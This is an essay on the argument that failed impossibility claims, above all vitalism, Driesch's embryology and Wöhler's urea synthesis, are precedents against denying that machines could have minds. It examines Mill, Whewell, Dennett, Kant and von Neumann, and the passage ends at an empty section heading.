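# Vitalism and other failed impossibility claims as precedents for machine minds

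## The argument from past failures

Vitalism is the view that living things depend on a force, principle or kind of law not found in non-living matter. Many chemists and physiologists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held some form of it, and hardly any biologist does now. Its rival, mechanism, is the view that a phenomenon comes from the ordinary physical and chemical behaviour of its parts. Philosophers who think that a machine could have a mind often point to the outcome of that dispute, and to similar mistakes about chemistry and flight. They argue that people who find it obvious that a machine could not think may be making the same error as those who once found it obvious that mere matter could not live.

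Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Educated people declared that certain things, among them the growth of an embryo, the making of an organic compound and the flight of a heavy machine, could not come about through ordinary mechanism.
2. They based these declarations on what they could or could not conceive.
3. The declarations proved false.
4. The claim that no machine could have a mind has the same kind of basis.
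5. So the claim that no machine could have a mind deserves little trust.

Armchair impossibility claims are based on concepts or on what people can imagine, rather than on measurement or proof. The argument from past failures is that such claims have a bad record, so we should distrust the claim that machines cannot have minds.

The best-known modern statement of the argument is *Could a Machine Think?*, an article by Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California at San Diego, in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*. They were answering John Searle, who had argued that a system could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols, and give perfect answers, without understanding any Chinese. The Churchlands replied that this kind of scepticism had ample precedent in the history of science, and they listed a few examples. They concluded that what even highly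 intelligent people can or cannot imagine often has nothing to do with what is true.

### A modest and an ambitious version

The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one, and writers shift between them. The modest version is that people's inability to conceive of a machine with a mind is poor evidence that such a machine is impossible. The ambitious version is that machine minds are probably possible.

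The gap between the two is wide. A broken thermometer that reads below freezing gives nobody a reason to think the day is warm. The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let D stand for the fact that thoughtful people declare machine minds inconceivable. Then:

odds that machine minds are possible, given D = (odds before considering D) × (probability of D if they are possible ÷ probability of D if they are impossible)

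In the modest version, the last fraction is close to 1. People would probably make such declarations whether or not they were true, so the declarations should not shift the odds much from where the other evidence put them, whether high or low. The ambitious version requires those odds to be high, and a list of failed impossibility claims cannot show that they are, because it leaves out the claims that held.

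The Churchlands made only the modest version of the argument. They agreed with Searle that neither the man in the room nor the room as a whole understood Chinese. They also allowed that his key premise, that handling symbols by rule is never enough to give them meaning, might be true, but they objected that he could not claim to know it. They based their forecasts on different evidence. They thought the prospects of classical AI, which tried to build minds out of explicit rules for manipulating symbols, were poor because its performance had disappointed. Extra speed and memory had begun to bring smaller gains in the late 1970s. Programs for recognising objects took far longer than a real visual system does, although signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Neuroscience and early work on neural networks gave the Churchlands more hope for systems built on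 the brain's own plan.

### Grounds for saying "impossible"

A ground is a priori if a person can defend it without observation, by analysing what words mean, considering what can be imagined, or proving a theorem. An empirical ground rests on experience. "Experience" here means observing that something is the case, with experiment as an aid to observation. John Stuart Mill generally used the word this way, according to the introduction to Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic*. A theorem is a priori, but it is not an armchair impossibility claim, because it has a proof. The Churchlands' doubts about classical AI were empirical.

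Real disputes are seldom so neat, and vitalism is a good example. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, distinguishes several theses called vitalism. Some vitalists held that only living tissue can produce organic chemicals. Others held that only a vital factor can regulate an organism's development, or that forces found nowhere else maintain living tissue. He argues that experiments could always have refuted the thesis about organic chemicals. Chemists doubted whether the laws they knew would let anyone make such a compound in a laboratory, but they were not asking how any possible law could. If he is right, step 2 of the argument is false, or only partly true, of at least one famous case, and we can learn less about intuitions from a failure of that kind than it seems.

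### What a machine might lack

Someone who says "no machine could have a mind" may be denying any of at least three things. One is that a machine could behave intelligently. Alan Turing's test measures only behaviour. A machine passes if nobody can tell its typed replies from a person's. It is hard to argue that no machine could behave as people do because, as Churchland and Churchland explain, results by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church imply that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. A sceptic must therefore argue either that human behaviour follows no such function or that nobody will find the program and run it at a useful speed.

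Understanding is distinct from behaviour. Searle granted the behaviour for the sake of argument but denied that the symbols meant anything to the system producing it. Conscious experience is distinct from both. A person in pain winces and avoids the cause, but the pain also feels like something. A machine might conceivably understand a sentence and feel nothing, and many animals presumably feel a good deal without understanding any sentences. The Churchlands combined these in the phrase "conscious intelligence", which makes their argument look more general than it is. A machine that does what people said it could not do directly refutes a denial about behaviour, but it refutes a denial about experience only if some further premise links behaviour to experience.

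Much of the disagreement is about the difference between simulating a process, which means modeling it, and duplicating it, which means producing the process itself. A program that models digestion does not break down any food, but a program that models addition does add. The distinction therefore cannot settle whether a program could think without an argument about which case thinking resembles. Defenders of classical AI took thinking to be like addition, while Searle took it to be like digestion.

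Searle's position also shows that the relevance of vitalism's failure depends on exactly what is being denied. LaPorte quotes him, in 1984 and again in 1996, citing that failure as grounds for optimism about consciousness. Once biologists understood the processes of life, Searle argued, it no longer seemed mysterious that matter should be alive, and the same should happen with the brain. He thus used the precedent to argue that brain tissue can produce consciousness, while denying that a program could produce understanding. These positions are consistent, because a precedent may support the claim that matter can have a mind without supporting the claim that running a program is enough for one.

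### Mill and Whewell on the inconceivable

The argument is much older than the computer. Mill made the general case in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he attacked the maxim that whatever is inconceivable must be false. He traced the maxim's appeal to habit. Someone who has often encountered two things together, and never apart, finds it increasingly hard to think of them separately and may eventually be unable to. The person then mistakes this acquired inability for a fact about nature.

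One of Mill's examples was the antipodes, the far side of the earth. Learned people had long denied that anyone could live there, because they could not conceive of people whose heads pointed the same way as their own feet. Another was gravity. The followers of Descartes held it self-evident that a thing cannot act where it is not, so they denied that the sun could pull on the earth and explained the planets' motions by whirlpools of invisible matter. Newton himself wrote to the scholar Richard Bentley that action at a distance through empty space was an absurdity which nobody with "a competent faculty of thinking" could believe, and he supposed that a subtle ether carried the force. Mill said that by his own day nobody had any trouble with action at a distance. He thought that every scientist tempted to call a fact impossible because it seemed inconceivable should hang Newton's passage on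 the wall.

Later physics has weakened the example somewhat. In Einstein's theory of general relativity, gravitational influence travels through spacetime at the speed of light, and no body acts immediately on a distant one. On that point, Newton's discomfort with action at a distance looks more justified than Mill's acceptance of it. Mill's lesson can survive this, since theory and observation settled how gravity works, rather than the appeal to absurdity. But the case is no longer a clear example of an armchair claim that proved false. Mill's passing remark about light has held up better. He noted that scientists of his time still could not conceive of sunlight reaching the earth without a medium to carry it, and physicists gave up that medium early in the twentieth century.

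Mill considered the objection that the antipodes were never inconceivable, since people now conceive of them easily. On this view, the maxim that the inconceivable cannot be true was sound, and people had misapplied it. He answered that the maxim would then be useless, because if the learned can be wrong about what is inconceivable, nobody can safely call anything inconceivable except a contradiction in terms. A sceptic about machine minds could therefore escape Mill's criticism by deriving an actual contradiction from the idea of a thinking machine, but not by reporting that the idea seems absurd.

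He applied the point to minds himself, about a century before the first electronic computers. His list of supposedly self-evident propositions included the claim that matter cannot think. He wrote that people believe this because they cannot conceive of thought as attached to any arrangement of material particles. This is the modest version of the argument, since he expressly declined to say whether the claim was true.

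Mill's main opponent was William Whewell, the Cambridge polymath who invented the word "scientist". The two were on more cordial terms than the dispute suggests. Whewell recalled in *On the Philosophy of Discovery, Chapters Historical and Critical* that Mill had credited Whewell's books of 1837 and 1840 with making part of the *Logic* possible, then disagreed with them on fundamental points.

Whewell held that some truths about the world are necessary and that experience alone cannot show this. Seeing many white snowfalls can show that snow is white, but not that it must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he thought knowledge has a subjective side, made up of ideas, as well as an objective one. The mind supplies what he called Fundamental Ideas, such as Space, Cause and Substance. These are vague at first, but scientific work makes them distinct,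 and a person can then see that certain things follow from them. Physicists needed experiments to discover that a moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it, but Whewell thought that anyone with a clear idea of cause could afterwards see that this had to be so. According to the encyclopedia, he explained why ideas in the mind fit the world outside it by saying that God had made both to match.

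Mill used Whewell's own examples against him. Whewell had written that nobody can conceive of a world in which the chemical elements combine in any proportions instead of fixed ones. Mill pointed out that chemists had established this law so recently that its discoverer was still alive. Within one lifetime, a surprising experimental result had come to seem necessary to a very able man. Whewell replied that he had meant only what people can *distinctly* conceive, and that some necessary truths may at first be visible to very few people.

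This reply is the most useful part of the exchange for a sceptic about machine minds, who can say that the people who denied the antipodes had muddled ideas, whereas the idea of a mind is clear enough to rule machines out. But Whewell held that ideas become clear through a long history of successful science, which the science of mind has not had. Churchland and Churchland complained that people have only an uninformed, common-sense grasp of the things Searle's argument is about. If they are right, Whewell's own theory implies that it is too early to rule machines out. Mill extended his view to arithmetic, which he thought people learn by generalising from pebbles and other countable things. Few philosophers agree with him about arithmetic, but one can accept what he said about the antipodes without doing so.

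### Dennett's "Philosophers' Syndrome"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought Mill's complaint into the modern debate. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity "Philosophers' Syndrome". He explained the failure differently from Mill. In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, he considered why earlier thinkers never asked what a million tiny gears, each spinning millions of times a second, could or could not do. The idea involved no contradiction, and they had all the concepts it required, but they had no way to take it seriously. He suggested that their "sense of silliness" limits philosophers exploring what is possible as much as any grasp of logic does. This explanation fits machines better than Mill's theory of habit does, because the number and speed of a machine's operations are often what make it hard to imagine what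 the machine could do.

Dennett later made the same charge against people who say they *can* conceive of something. Philosophers' zombies are imaginary beings physically just like people but without experience, and he held that those who claim to conceive of them underestimate how much they would have to imagine. If he is right, imagination is weak evidence for possibility as well as for impossibility, and picturing a talking robot with a rich inner life does not show that there could be one.

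Dennett's critics reply that some intuitions deserve more respect. Williams and Barwich describe the standard complaint, that Dennett ignores obvious first-person intuitions to protect his commitment to a scientific picture of the world, and they find an element of truth in it. He did deny that such intuitions have any privileged status. The critics have a point about the historical comparison. People who rejected the antipodes were guessing about a distant place, and their mistake gives little reason to doubt someone who reports being in pain, since that person is not guessing about anything distant. Past mistakes give more reason to doubt the step from "I am in pain" to "no machine could be in pain", because that is again a claim about things the speaker has not examined.

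### Four questions for each case

How much a past failure counts against present scepticism about machines depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What exactly did people deny? They may have said that a thing could not happen at all, or only that it could not happen by a certain means.
2. On what ground did they deny it? The ground may have been a concept, a failure to imagine, a run of disappointing experiments, or a mixture.
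3. What overturned the denial? An experiment, a working machine and a new theory are different kinds of answer, and sometimes people just lost interest in the question.
4. Does the ground resemble the one that sceptics now offer about minds?

People once denied that anyone could live in the antipodes, on the far side of the earth, because they could not picture it. Travellers who went far enough south found inhabitants. Mill found much the same reason behind the claim that "matter cannot think". That claim is harder to test by going to look, at least where experience is concerned, because nobody can observe from inside a machine whether it feels anything.

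## Vital forces: the claim that no machine could develop or reproduce

Vitalists agreed that living things are special but on little else, and only some of them said that anything was impossible. In *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought*, Wolfe complains that scholars have used "vitalism" loosely enough to cover Locke, Hume and Adam Smith. He suggests keeping the term for theories in which the difference between life and non-life is crucial.

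### Varieties of vitalism

Many Renaissance writers believed that a spirit ran through the whole universe, including planets and stones. Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734), a German professor of medicine, helped to narrow the idea to organisms. He thought of life as resistance to decay. A body rots once it dies, so he supposed that a soul prevents this while it lives. Greco's *Vitalism now* calls this a justifiable error. The physics of Stahl's time had no account of how matter could organise itself, so it was reasonable to conclude that something else organised it.

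Most later vitalists of the eighteenth century rejected Stahl's appeal to a soul. A group of physicians at Montpellier, the first to call themselves vitalists, spoke of a "vital principle". According to Greco, historians now read this phrase as a placeholder for something the physicians expected natural science to explain one day. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat and the German chemist Justus Liebig believed in vital forces but thought these forces arose from how living matter is organised. As LaPorte explains, they treated such forces like gravity. Newton had described what gravity does without saying what it is, and a physiologist could hope to do the same for a force that regulates digestion.

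The physiologist Claude Bernard held a milder view, which he called "physical vitalism". He accepted that physical and chemical causes determine what happens in a body, but he objected to chemists and physicists who wanted to absorb physiology into their own subjects. He thought biology had its own problems and point of view. Many biologists today would agree with him, though few would call themselves vitalists.

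Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics, went much further than Bernard. In 1852 he judged that the animal body probably does not work as a heat engine. He was right, since muscles turn chemical energy into movement without first turning it into heat. But he also argued that everyone knows from consciousness that the will directs some of the body's movements. He concluded that living creatures must be able to apply forces directly to particles inside themselves. About forty years later he wrote that the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed was infinitely different from anything that a "fortuitous concourse of atoms" could produce. Kelvin was right that atoms colliding at random would not make an oak, but his impossibility claim had a gap. A seed is already a highly organised arrangement of atoms, and a mechanist could say that its growth follows from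 that arrangement.

### What became of seven vitalist claims

The full list of vitalist claims that LaPorte distinguishes has seven entries, and they met quite different fates:

| Vitalist claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Only living tissue can produce organic chemicals | Chemists refuted it by making such chemicals in the laboratory |
| Only a vital factor can regulate development | Nearly all biologists dropped it, long before they understood how development works |
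| Forces that occur nowhere else maintain living tissue | Scientists dropped it, because nobody found the forces |
| Sensation and consciousness belong to an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, and some philosophers still defend a version of it |
| Free agency belongs to an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, and some philosophers still defend a version of it |
| Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics | Many biologists and philosophers still defend it, for some meanings of "reduced" |
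| Life is an emergent property, in some way new compared with the properties of its parts | Many biologists and philosophers still defend it |

The dispute over reduction has lasted because "reduction" has several meanings. Bichat and Liebig would have agreed that organisms consist entirely of materials that chemists recognise. The biologist Ernst Mayr also agreed, but he denied that the chemistry of DNA had reduced genetics to chemistry, since ideas such as "mutation" and "recombination" do not appear in chemistry textbooks.

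Experiments also moved the boundary between vitalists and mechanists. In the eighteenth century, vitalists thought that every phenomenon of life was beyond scientific description, and a mechanist needed only to say that physics and chemistry could describe many of them. By the nineteenth century, vitalists had become more cautious, and a mechanist had to say that physics and chemistry could describe them all.

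LaPorte adds that the word "vitalism" has changed meaning since the controversy, and that people now apply it only to the claims that failed. This matters for the argument from past failures because, if biologists stop calling a claim vitalist once they decide it is respectable, vitalism will seem to have been wrong about everything, even if the vitalists got some things right. A fair count of vitalist claims would therefore include Bernard's.

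### Kant and the blade of grass

Immanuel Kant defended the claim that no machine could do what organisms do. In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he compared an organism with a watch. One wheel in a watch moves another, but no wheel makes another, and a watch neither repairs itself nor produces more watches. Organisms produce their own parts, repair themselves and reproduce, so Kant concluded that an organism is more than a machine. He also declared it absurd for humans to hope that another Newton would one day explain how even a blade of grass comes about through natural laws that no intention had arranged.

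Kant was making a claim about human understanding. He thought that people can make sense of organisms only by treating them as if someone had designed them. He allowed that nature might still produce organisms mechanically, in a way that people could never grasp. Although he based his claim about understanding on reasoning rather than experiment, it is weaker than the claim that mechanism cannot produce life.

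In 1868 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel announced that Charles Darwin was the Newton Kant had thought impossible. Haeckel was about half right. Darwin explained how plants could come to look designed without a designer. Individual plants vary, the better-adapted ones leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the features that helped. That answers Kant's point about intention. But Darwin's explanation starts from plants that already grow and reproduce, so it does not explain how a seed turns into a blade of grass. Embryologists took up that problem in the 1880s.

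### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

The German embryologist Wilhelm Roux thought that a fertilised egg contains a complicated set of hereditary parts, and that each cell division divides these parts between the new cells. On this view, an early cell builds only one region of the body because it has received only the parts for that region. If so, when one of the first two cells is destroyed, the other should develop into only half an animal.

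Roux tried this on frogs and published the result in 1888. He waited until the egg had divided into two cells, killed one with a hot needle and left it in place. The other cell developed into half an embryo, like a normal one cut down the middle. Roux inferred that his theory was right and that development is mechanical.

Three years later another German embryologist, Hans Driesch, set out to repeat the experiment on sea urchins, whose eggs can survive rough handling. He shook the embryos hard at the two-cell stage. Sometimes this killed one of the cells, and sometimes it separated the two. Driesch then watched what a single surviving cell would do:

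1. At first it divided exactly as half an embryo would. When a normal embryo would have had sixteen cells, this one had eight, and they formed half of the usual pattern.
2. By the evening of the first day it had about two hundred cells, arranged in an open hemisphere. Driesch noticed that the rim had begun to bend inwards.
3. The next morning a small but complete hollow ball was swimming about in the dish. Driesch still expected Roux to be right, and he predicted that the gut would form as half a tube.
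4. A day later the embryo had a whole gut. It went on to become a whole larva of the normal shape, only smaller.

This was the opposite of Roux's result. If one of the two cells can make a complete larva, the first division cannot have split the hereditary parts between them. Driesch then squeezed eggs between glass plates so that their cells formed a flat sheet. This gave nearly every cell nucleus the wrong neighbours, but the eggs still grew into normal larvae when he removed the plates.

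Other experimenters soon explained the disagreement. In 1895 the American zoologist T. H. Morgan repeated Roux's operation on frogs and found that the surviving cell made half an embryo if he left it alone, but could make a whole one if he turned it over, which let the egg's contents rearrange. In *Optimized protocols for generating half-sized embryos from separated first two blastomeres* (2025), Orlov, Timoshina and colleagues completely separated the first two cells in both frogs and sea urchins. They raised well-proportioned half-sized tadpoles, as well as half-sized sea urchin larvae. The sea urchins began as open cups that later closed, as Driesch had described.

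In 1893, two years after he saw the small larvae, Driesch was still suggesting a physical explanation, in which every tiny part of the egg had a direction built into it, like a small magnet. A piece of a broken magnet is still a magnet with two poles, and perhaps a piece of a broken egg could be a whole egg in the same way. An argument about what machines can do later convinced him of vitalism, and he first published his proof of it in 1899.

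### Driesch's two proofs

Driesch presented the argument at length in his Gifford lectures at the University of Aberdeen in 1907. He began with a formula for what he had seen. The fate of a cell, he said, depends on three things:

fate of a cell = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the piece of embryo containing the cell, l is the cell's position in that piece, and E is whatever keeps the proportions normal. Driesch could change s and l with a knife, but E stayed the same, and he wanted to know what it was.

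He defined a machine generously, as any particular arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a particular effect. Then he argued that E could not be one:

1. Many different pieces of an embryo can each grow into a whole animal, so each piece would have to contain the whole machine.
2. These pieces overlap. A cell at the edge of one possible piece is in the middle of another, so it would have to serve as one component in the first and a different component in the second.
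3. Every part of the embryo would therefore have to contain every part of the machine.
4. A machine that is the same in all its parts is absurd.

Driesch concluded that E is a basic element of nature that physics and chemistry do not cover. He called it *entelechy*, a term he took from Aristotle.

Driesch's other proof was about reproduction. All the eggs in an ovary descend from a single cell through a long series of divisions, and each of them can produce a whole animal. If a machine were responsible, it would have to divide hundreds of times and still be complete after every division, which Driesch thought plainly impossible. He considered the reply that the machine might be built only after the divisions, in each finished egg. But if another machine built it, he said, the same problem would apply to that machine.

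In both proofs, Driesch listed the possible explanations, rejected all but one and accepted the one that remained. He said he did not see how a natural science could argue in any other way. But such an argument works only if the list is complete, and Driesch based his list on what he could imagine a machine doing.

### How half a tissue can make a whole pattern

The biologist Wolpert (2011) recalled that Driesch's own experiment led him to the theory that counters Driesch's proof about cutting, the theory of positional information, which he published in 1969. Driesch's small larvae reminded Wolpert of a flag, which has the same pattern at any size. He proposed that cells detect their position, as if from a system of coordinates, and develop accordingly.

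Take a row of 90 cells that has to form three equal zones, like the blue, white and red of the French flag. Suppose that a chemical signal has strength 1 at the left end and falls evenly to 0 at the right end. If the row has length L, then at a distance x from the left end:

signal = 1 − x/L

All the cells follow the same rule. A cell turns blue if the signal is above 2/3, white if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and red if it is below 1/3. The signal falls to 2/3 a third of the way along the row and to 1/3 two thirds of the way along, so there are 30 cells of each colour.

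Cutting the row in half leaves a left piece of 45 cells. If the signal stays as it was, it falls only from 1 to 1/2 along this piece, which forms 30 blue cells, 15 white ones and no red ones. This partial flag resembles what Roux found. But if the signal adjusts to fall from 1 to 0 across the piece, it reaches 2/3 after 15 cells and 1/3 after 30. The piece then forms three zones of 15 cells, a complete flag at half the size.

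A cell 20 places from the left end has a signal of about 0.78 in the long row, so it turns blue. In the short row its signal is about 0.56, so it turns white. Its fate depends on its position and on the size of the piece, as Driesch's formula requires. In this model E consists of the two thresholds and the rule for responding to them, which are the same in every cell. Driesch was therefore right that every part would have to contain the whole machine, but wrong to think this absurd. Nearly every cell in an animal carries a complete set of the animal's genes, and the cells differ because they use different ones.

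Driesch had considered a diffusing signal, but he dismissed it in a footnote for two reasons. The first was that a signal varying only in strength could hardly produce different kinds of structures. But a cell can switch on one set of genes above a threshold strength and another set below it. His second, better reason was that signals spreading independently from the two ends of a piece would build normal-sized structures at each end and nothing in the middle, which is true of signals with a fixed reach.

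So the signal has to rescale, and this has to be explained without an entelechy. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested a simple mechanism in 1970. As *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* (2024) describes it, one end of the tissue keeps the concentration of a diffusing protein at a fixed high value, and the other end keeps it at zero. Once the concentrations are steady, the same amount of protein must flow through every point between the ends, provided that none breaks down on the way. The flow is proportional to the steepness of the gradient, so the steepness must be the same everywhere, and the concentration falls in a straight line from the high value to zero. In a shorter tissue the line is steeper, but it still runs from the same high value to zero. Because the slope depends on the distance between the two ends, they no longer act independently, and Driesch's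 objection does not apply.

Real embryos are more complicated. Timoshina and Zaraisky (2026), in *Embryonic scaling*, point out that a living tissue cannot easily hold the far end of a gradient at a fixed value while the tissue grows and the protein breaks down. They find stronger experimental support for feedback, in which the molecules that form a gradient also adjust how far it reaches. They also describe genes whose activity changes with the size of the embryo. Orlov and colleagues report that one such gene, *bp10*, becomes more active in half-sized sea urchins. It encodes an enzyme that affects the stability of Chordin, a protein that helps to shape one of the embryo's main gradients. Both papers come from the laboratory that proposed this explanation, so independent confirmation would be welcome. But the broader idea that cells respond to thresholds in a gradient has plenty of support,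 and *Simulation of morphogen and tissue dynamics* (2018) concludes that current experimental evidence favours it.

Driesch also overstated what embryos can do. In a sea urchin, the first two divisions run from the top of the egg to the bottom, so each of the first four cells contains part of both ends. The third division cuts across the middle. Timoshina and Zaraisky note that if an experimenter then separates the upper four cells from the lower four, the two groups do not develop as equivalent small embryos. A piece of an embryo can form a smaller version of the whole pattern only if it keeps, or can rebuild, the information about which end is which. That is easier to understand if the pattern depends on physical differences between the ends of the egg than if an immaterial agent arranges it.

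### A machine that copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann answered the proof about reproduction, although he was not writing about Driesch. In a lecture in 1948 he asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. It seems that it could not, because a machine that makes cars is more complicated than a car. Von Neumann showed how to avoid the problem with a design in four parts:

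1. A *constructor* takes a description of any machine, collects the components and builds that machine.
2. A *copier* takes any description and duplicates it.
3. A *controller* runs the constructor, then runs the copier, puts the new description into the new machine and sets it free.
4. A *description* specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

Once the machine starts, the constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller adds the duplicate to the new machine. The offspring can then reproduce in the same way.

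Von Neumann had the machine use the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it symbol by symbol without following it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann later worked out a detailed version on an endless grid of squares, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

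Cells turned out to reproduce in much the same way. A cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins and also copies the DNA before it divides. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

His design shows where Driesch went wrong. Driesch pictured division as cutting a machine in two, and he was right that half a machine is not a machine, but a cell copies its instructions before it divides. Driesch asked what would build the new machine, and the answer is that the old one does. He also assumed that a machine able to build a three-dimensional body must have a matching three-dimensional structure. For a similar reason, he rejected chemical explanations of bodily form, remarking that no molecule has the form of a lion. But instructions do not need to resemble what they are used to build. A lion's cells, for example, build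 a lion using DNA, which is a long string.

### How far vitalism was an armchair claim

Much of vitalism was an ordinary scientific hypothesis that turned out to be false. Bichat and Liebig proposed forces that might have existed, and other scientists looked for them without success. LaPorte thinks Driesch's vitalism was an ordinary hypothesis too. In his view, Driesch denied that certain mechanisms exist, so discovering them would refute him.

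Driesch had excellent experimental evidence that a piece of an embryo can make a whole animal. To get from there to entelechy, he also needed the premise that no machine could do this, which he based on his idea of a machine and not on any experiment. The philosopher Garrett notes that Driesch claimed to have captured the essential nature of machines, and was not just generalising from the machines of his day. His two proofs are therefore armchair impossibility claims, even though he presented them alongside laboratory work. Kelvin's remark about atoms and Kant's remark about grass are also armchair claims, though Kant was talking about what people could understand.

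Biologists gave up on Driesch before anyone had answered him. LaPorte observes that few of them ever followed him, whether or not they had an account of the mechanism. One likely reason is that entelechy was of no use to them. Driesch's formula could predict where a part would grow back, but calling E an entelechy added nothing to the prediction. According to Garrett, the Second World War interrupted the wider debate, and people largely forgot it after the discovery of the double helix. That biologists abandoned vitalism is therefore weak evidence that anyone had refuted it. The threshold model and von Neumann's automaton are much better evidence, because each describes a mechanism that does what Driesch said no mechanism could do.

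Of all the vitalists, Driesch made the mistake that most resembles the one sceptics about machine minds may be making. He was an expert and knew the facts, but he went wrong because he could not imagine a kind of machine that nobody had yet described. His case differs from theirs in that anyone with a microscope could see what a sea urchin embryo does, so people agreed on what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong.

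## Organic compounds: the claim that only living things can make them

According to a popular story, a chemist ended vitalism in 1828. In this story, chemists believed that organic compounds such as sugar, starch and urea could form only in plants and animals, where a vital force put them together, until Friedrich Wöhler, a 27-year-old German chemist, made urea from inorganic materials. Mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen as urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals. His success supposedly showed that no vital force was needed. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* tells students that a single experiment "destroyed the theory of Vitalism".

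Wöhler did make urea, and he boasted to Jöns Jacob Berzelius, his former teacher in Stockholm, that he could do it without a kidney. According to *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000), most of the rest of the story is legend. Even if the whole story were true, it would refute only one of the vitalists' claims, since a vital force might still guide the growth of an embryo.

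### A failed attempt to make a salt

Wöhler was trying to make ammonium cyanate, a salt he expected to form from cyanic acid and ammonia, but each time he got white crystals that did not behave like a salt. He had seen the same crystals in a related reaction, which he described in 1824, and in 1828 he returned to identify them. According to the biographical entry *Wöhler, Friedrich*, he told Berzelius that he had wanted a small job that required no weighing.

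His best method was to treat lead cyanate with a solution of ammonia. In modern notation:

Pb(OCN)₂ + 2NH₃ + 2H₂O → Pb(OH)₂ + 2NH₄OCN

NH₄OCN → CO(NH₂)₂

The first line gives ammonium cyanate, the salt Wöhler wanted, and the second gives urea, which he got instead. Memorial University's *The Wöhler Synthesis of Urea (1828)* explains that ammonium cyanate, when warmed, breaks up into ammonia and cyanic acid, which recombine as urea.

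Wöhler reported in *On the Artificial Production of Urea* that the crystals did not react like an ammonium salt, which should give off ammonia when treated with caustic soda, or like a cyanate, which should release cyanic acid when treated with a stronger acid. Nitric acid produced glistening flakes, which reminded him of urea. He ran the same tests on pure urea from urine, found no difference, and concluded that the two were "absolutely identical compounds".

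He also compared their compositions. The English chemist William Prout had already analysed urea from urine, and Wöhler calculated what ammonium cyanate should contain:

| Element | Urea from urine, as Prout measured it | Ammonium cyanate, as Wöhler calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 46.65% | 46.78% |
| Carbon | 19.98% | 20.19% |
| Hydrogen | 6.67% | 6.59% |
| Oxygen | 26.65% | 26.24% |

Ramberg credits Wöhler with accurate analyses of both natural and synthetic urea. That seems too generous, since one column of figures is Prout's work and the other is calculated. Wöhler's own evidence that he had made urea was that his crystals reacted as urea does.

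Urea and ammonium cyanate each have one carbon atom, one oxygen atom, two nitrogen atoms and four hydrogen atoms, but they are different substances because the atoms are arranged differently. Chemists call such substances isomers. In ammonium cyanate, all four hydrogens are attached to one nitrogen, and the other nitrogen is joined to the carbon in a separate ion. In urea, the carbon is bonded to the oxygen and to both nitrogens, and each nitrogen has two hydrogens.

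In the 1820s most chemists assumed that no two compounds had the same composition. Wöhler had already found an exception when his analysis of silver cyanate, which is stable, matched Liebig's analysis of silver fulminate, which explodes. Each man at first suspected an error. Wöhler told Berzelius that he had made the new experiments to look for another such pair, and Berzelius named the phenomenon "isomerism" in 1830.

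### What chemists said at the time

Wöhler never mentioned a vital force in his paper. He remarked that he had produced an animal substance artificially from inorganic materials, called this noteworthy, and ended by discussing compounds with the same composition but different properties (isomers). Kinne-Saffran and Kinne (1999), in *Vitalism and synthesis of urea*, think his result did weaken vitalism significantly, but agree that he was more interested in isomers.

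Wöhler did ask Berzelius, though, whether his urea really counted as an organic substance made from inorganic ones, since chemists always started from something organic when they made cyanic acid and ammonia. He added that a *Naturphilosoph*, a follower of a German school of speculative philosophy he despised, would say that something organic had survived in the ingredients. Ramberg reads the remark as a sneer at vitalists and thinks Wöhler probably had vitalism in mind when he kept calling his urea "artificial".

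Berzelius replied with jokes about achieving immortality through urine. He found it odd that the properties of a salt had disappeared so completely, and he did not answer Wöhler's question. In 1830 the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas praised the discovery because it offered a clue to how atoms are arranged. Liebig came closest to the later legend. In 1837 he told a British audience that Wöhler had made urea without the help of "the vital functions", and that this was among the discoveries that had opened a new era in science. But he said very little about what it meant for the vital force. Wöhler and Liebig mentioned urea in forty-three of the letters they exchanged between 1829 and 1833, but did not refer to the 1828 synthesis in any of those letters.

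Defenders of the old claim could object to the ingredients or deny that urea was truly organic. LaPorte notes that Wöhler had obtained his cyanate from animal horn, so perhaps chemists could make urea only from something that had once been alive. Ramberg attributes the second objection to the physiologist Johannes Müller, while LaPorte attributes it to Berzelius. That objection had some basis, because chemists had no agreed definition of "organic". Wöhler had made oxalic acid, which occurs in rhubarb, four years before he identified his urea, and hardly anyone treated that as evidence against vitalism, perhaps because oxalic acid behaved enough like a mineral acid for chemists to class it as inorganic.

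Nine years after the synthesis of urea, Berzelius published a new edition of his chemistry textbook. Its 26-page introduction, which Wöhler translated into German, discussed how organic chemistry differed from inorganic. Berzelius wrote that the elements obey different laws in living bodies, and he described a vital force that, unlike gravity, was not one of the elements' original properties. He did not mention the urea synthesis.

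The historian Alan Rocke doubts that Berzelius was a vitalist in the usual sense. Ramberg suggests that organic chemists may have already abandoned vitalism by 1828, which would explain why so few of them commented on its end. Either way, there is little evidence that chemists were united and confident in the view that Wöhler is supposed to have overthrown.

### How the legend grew

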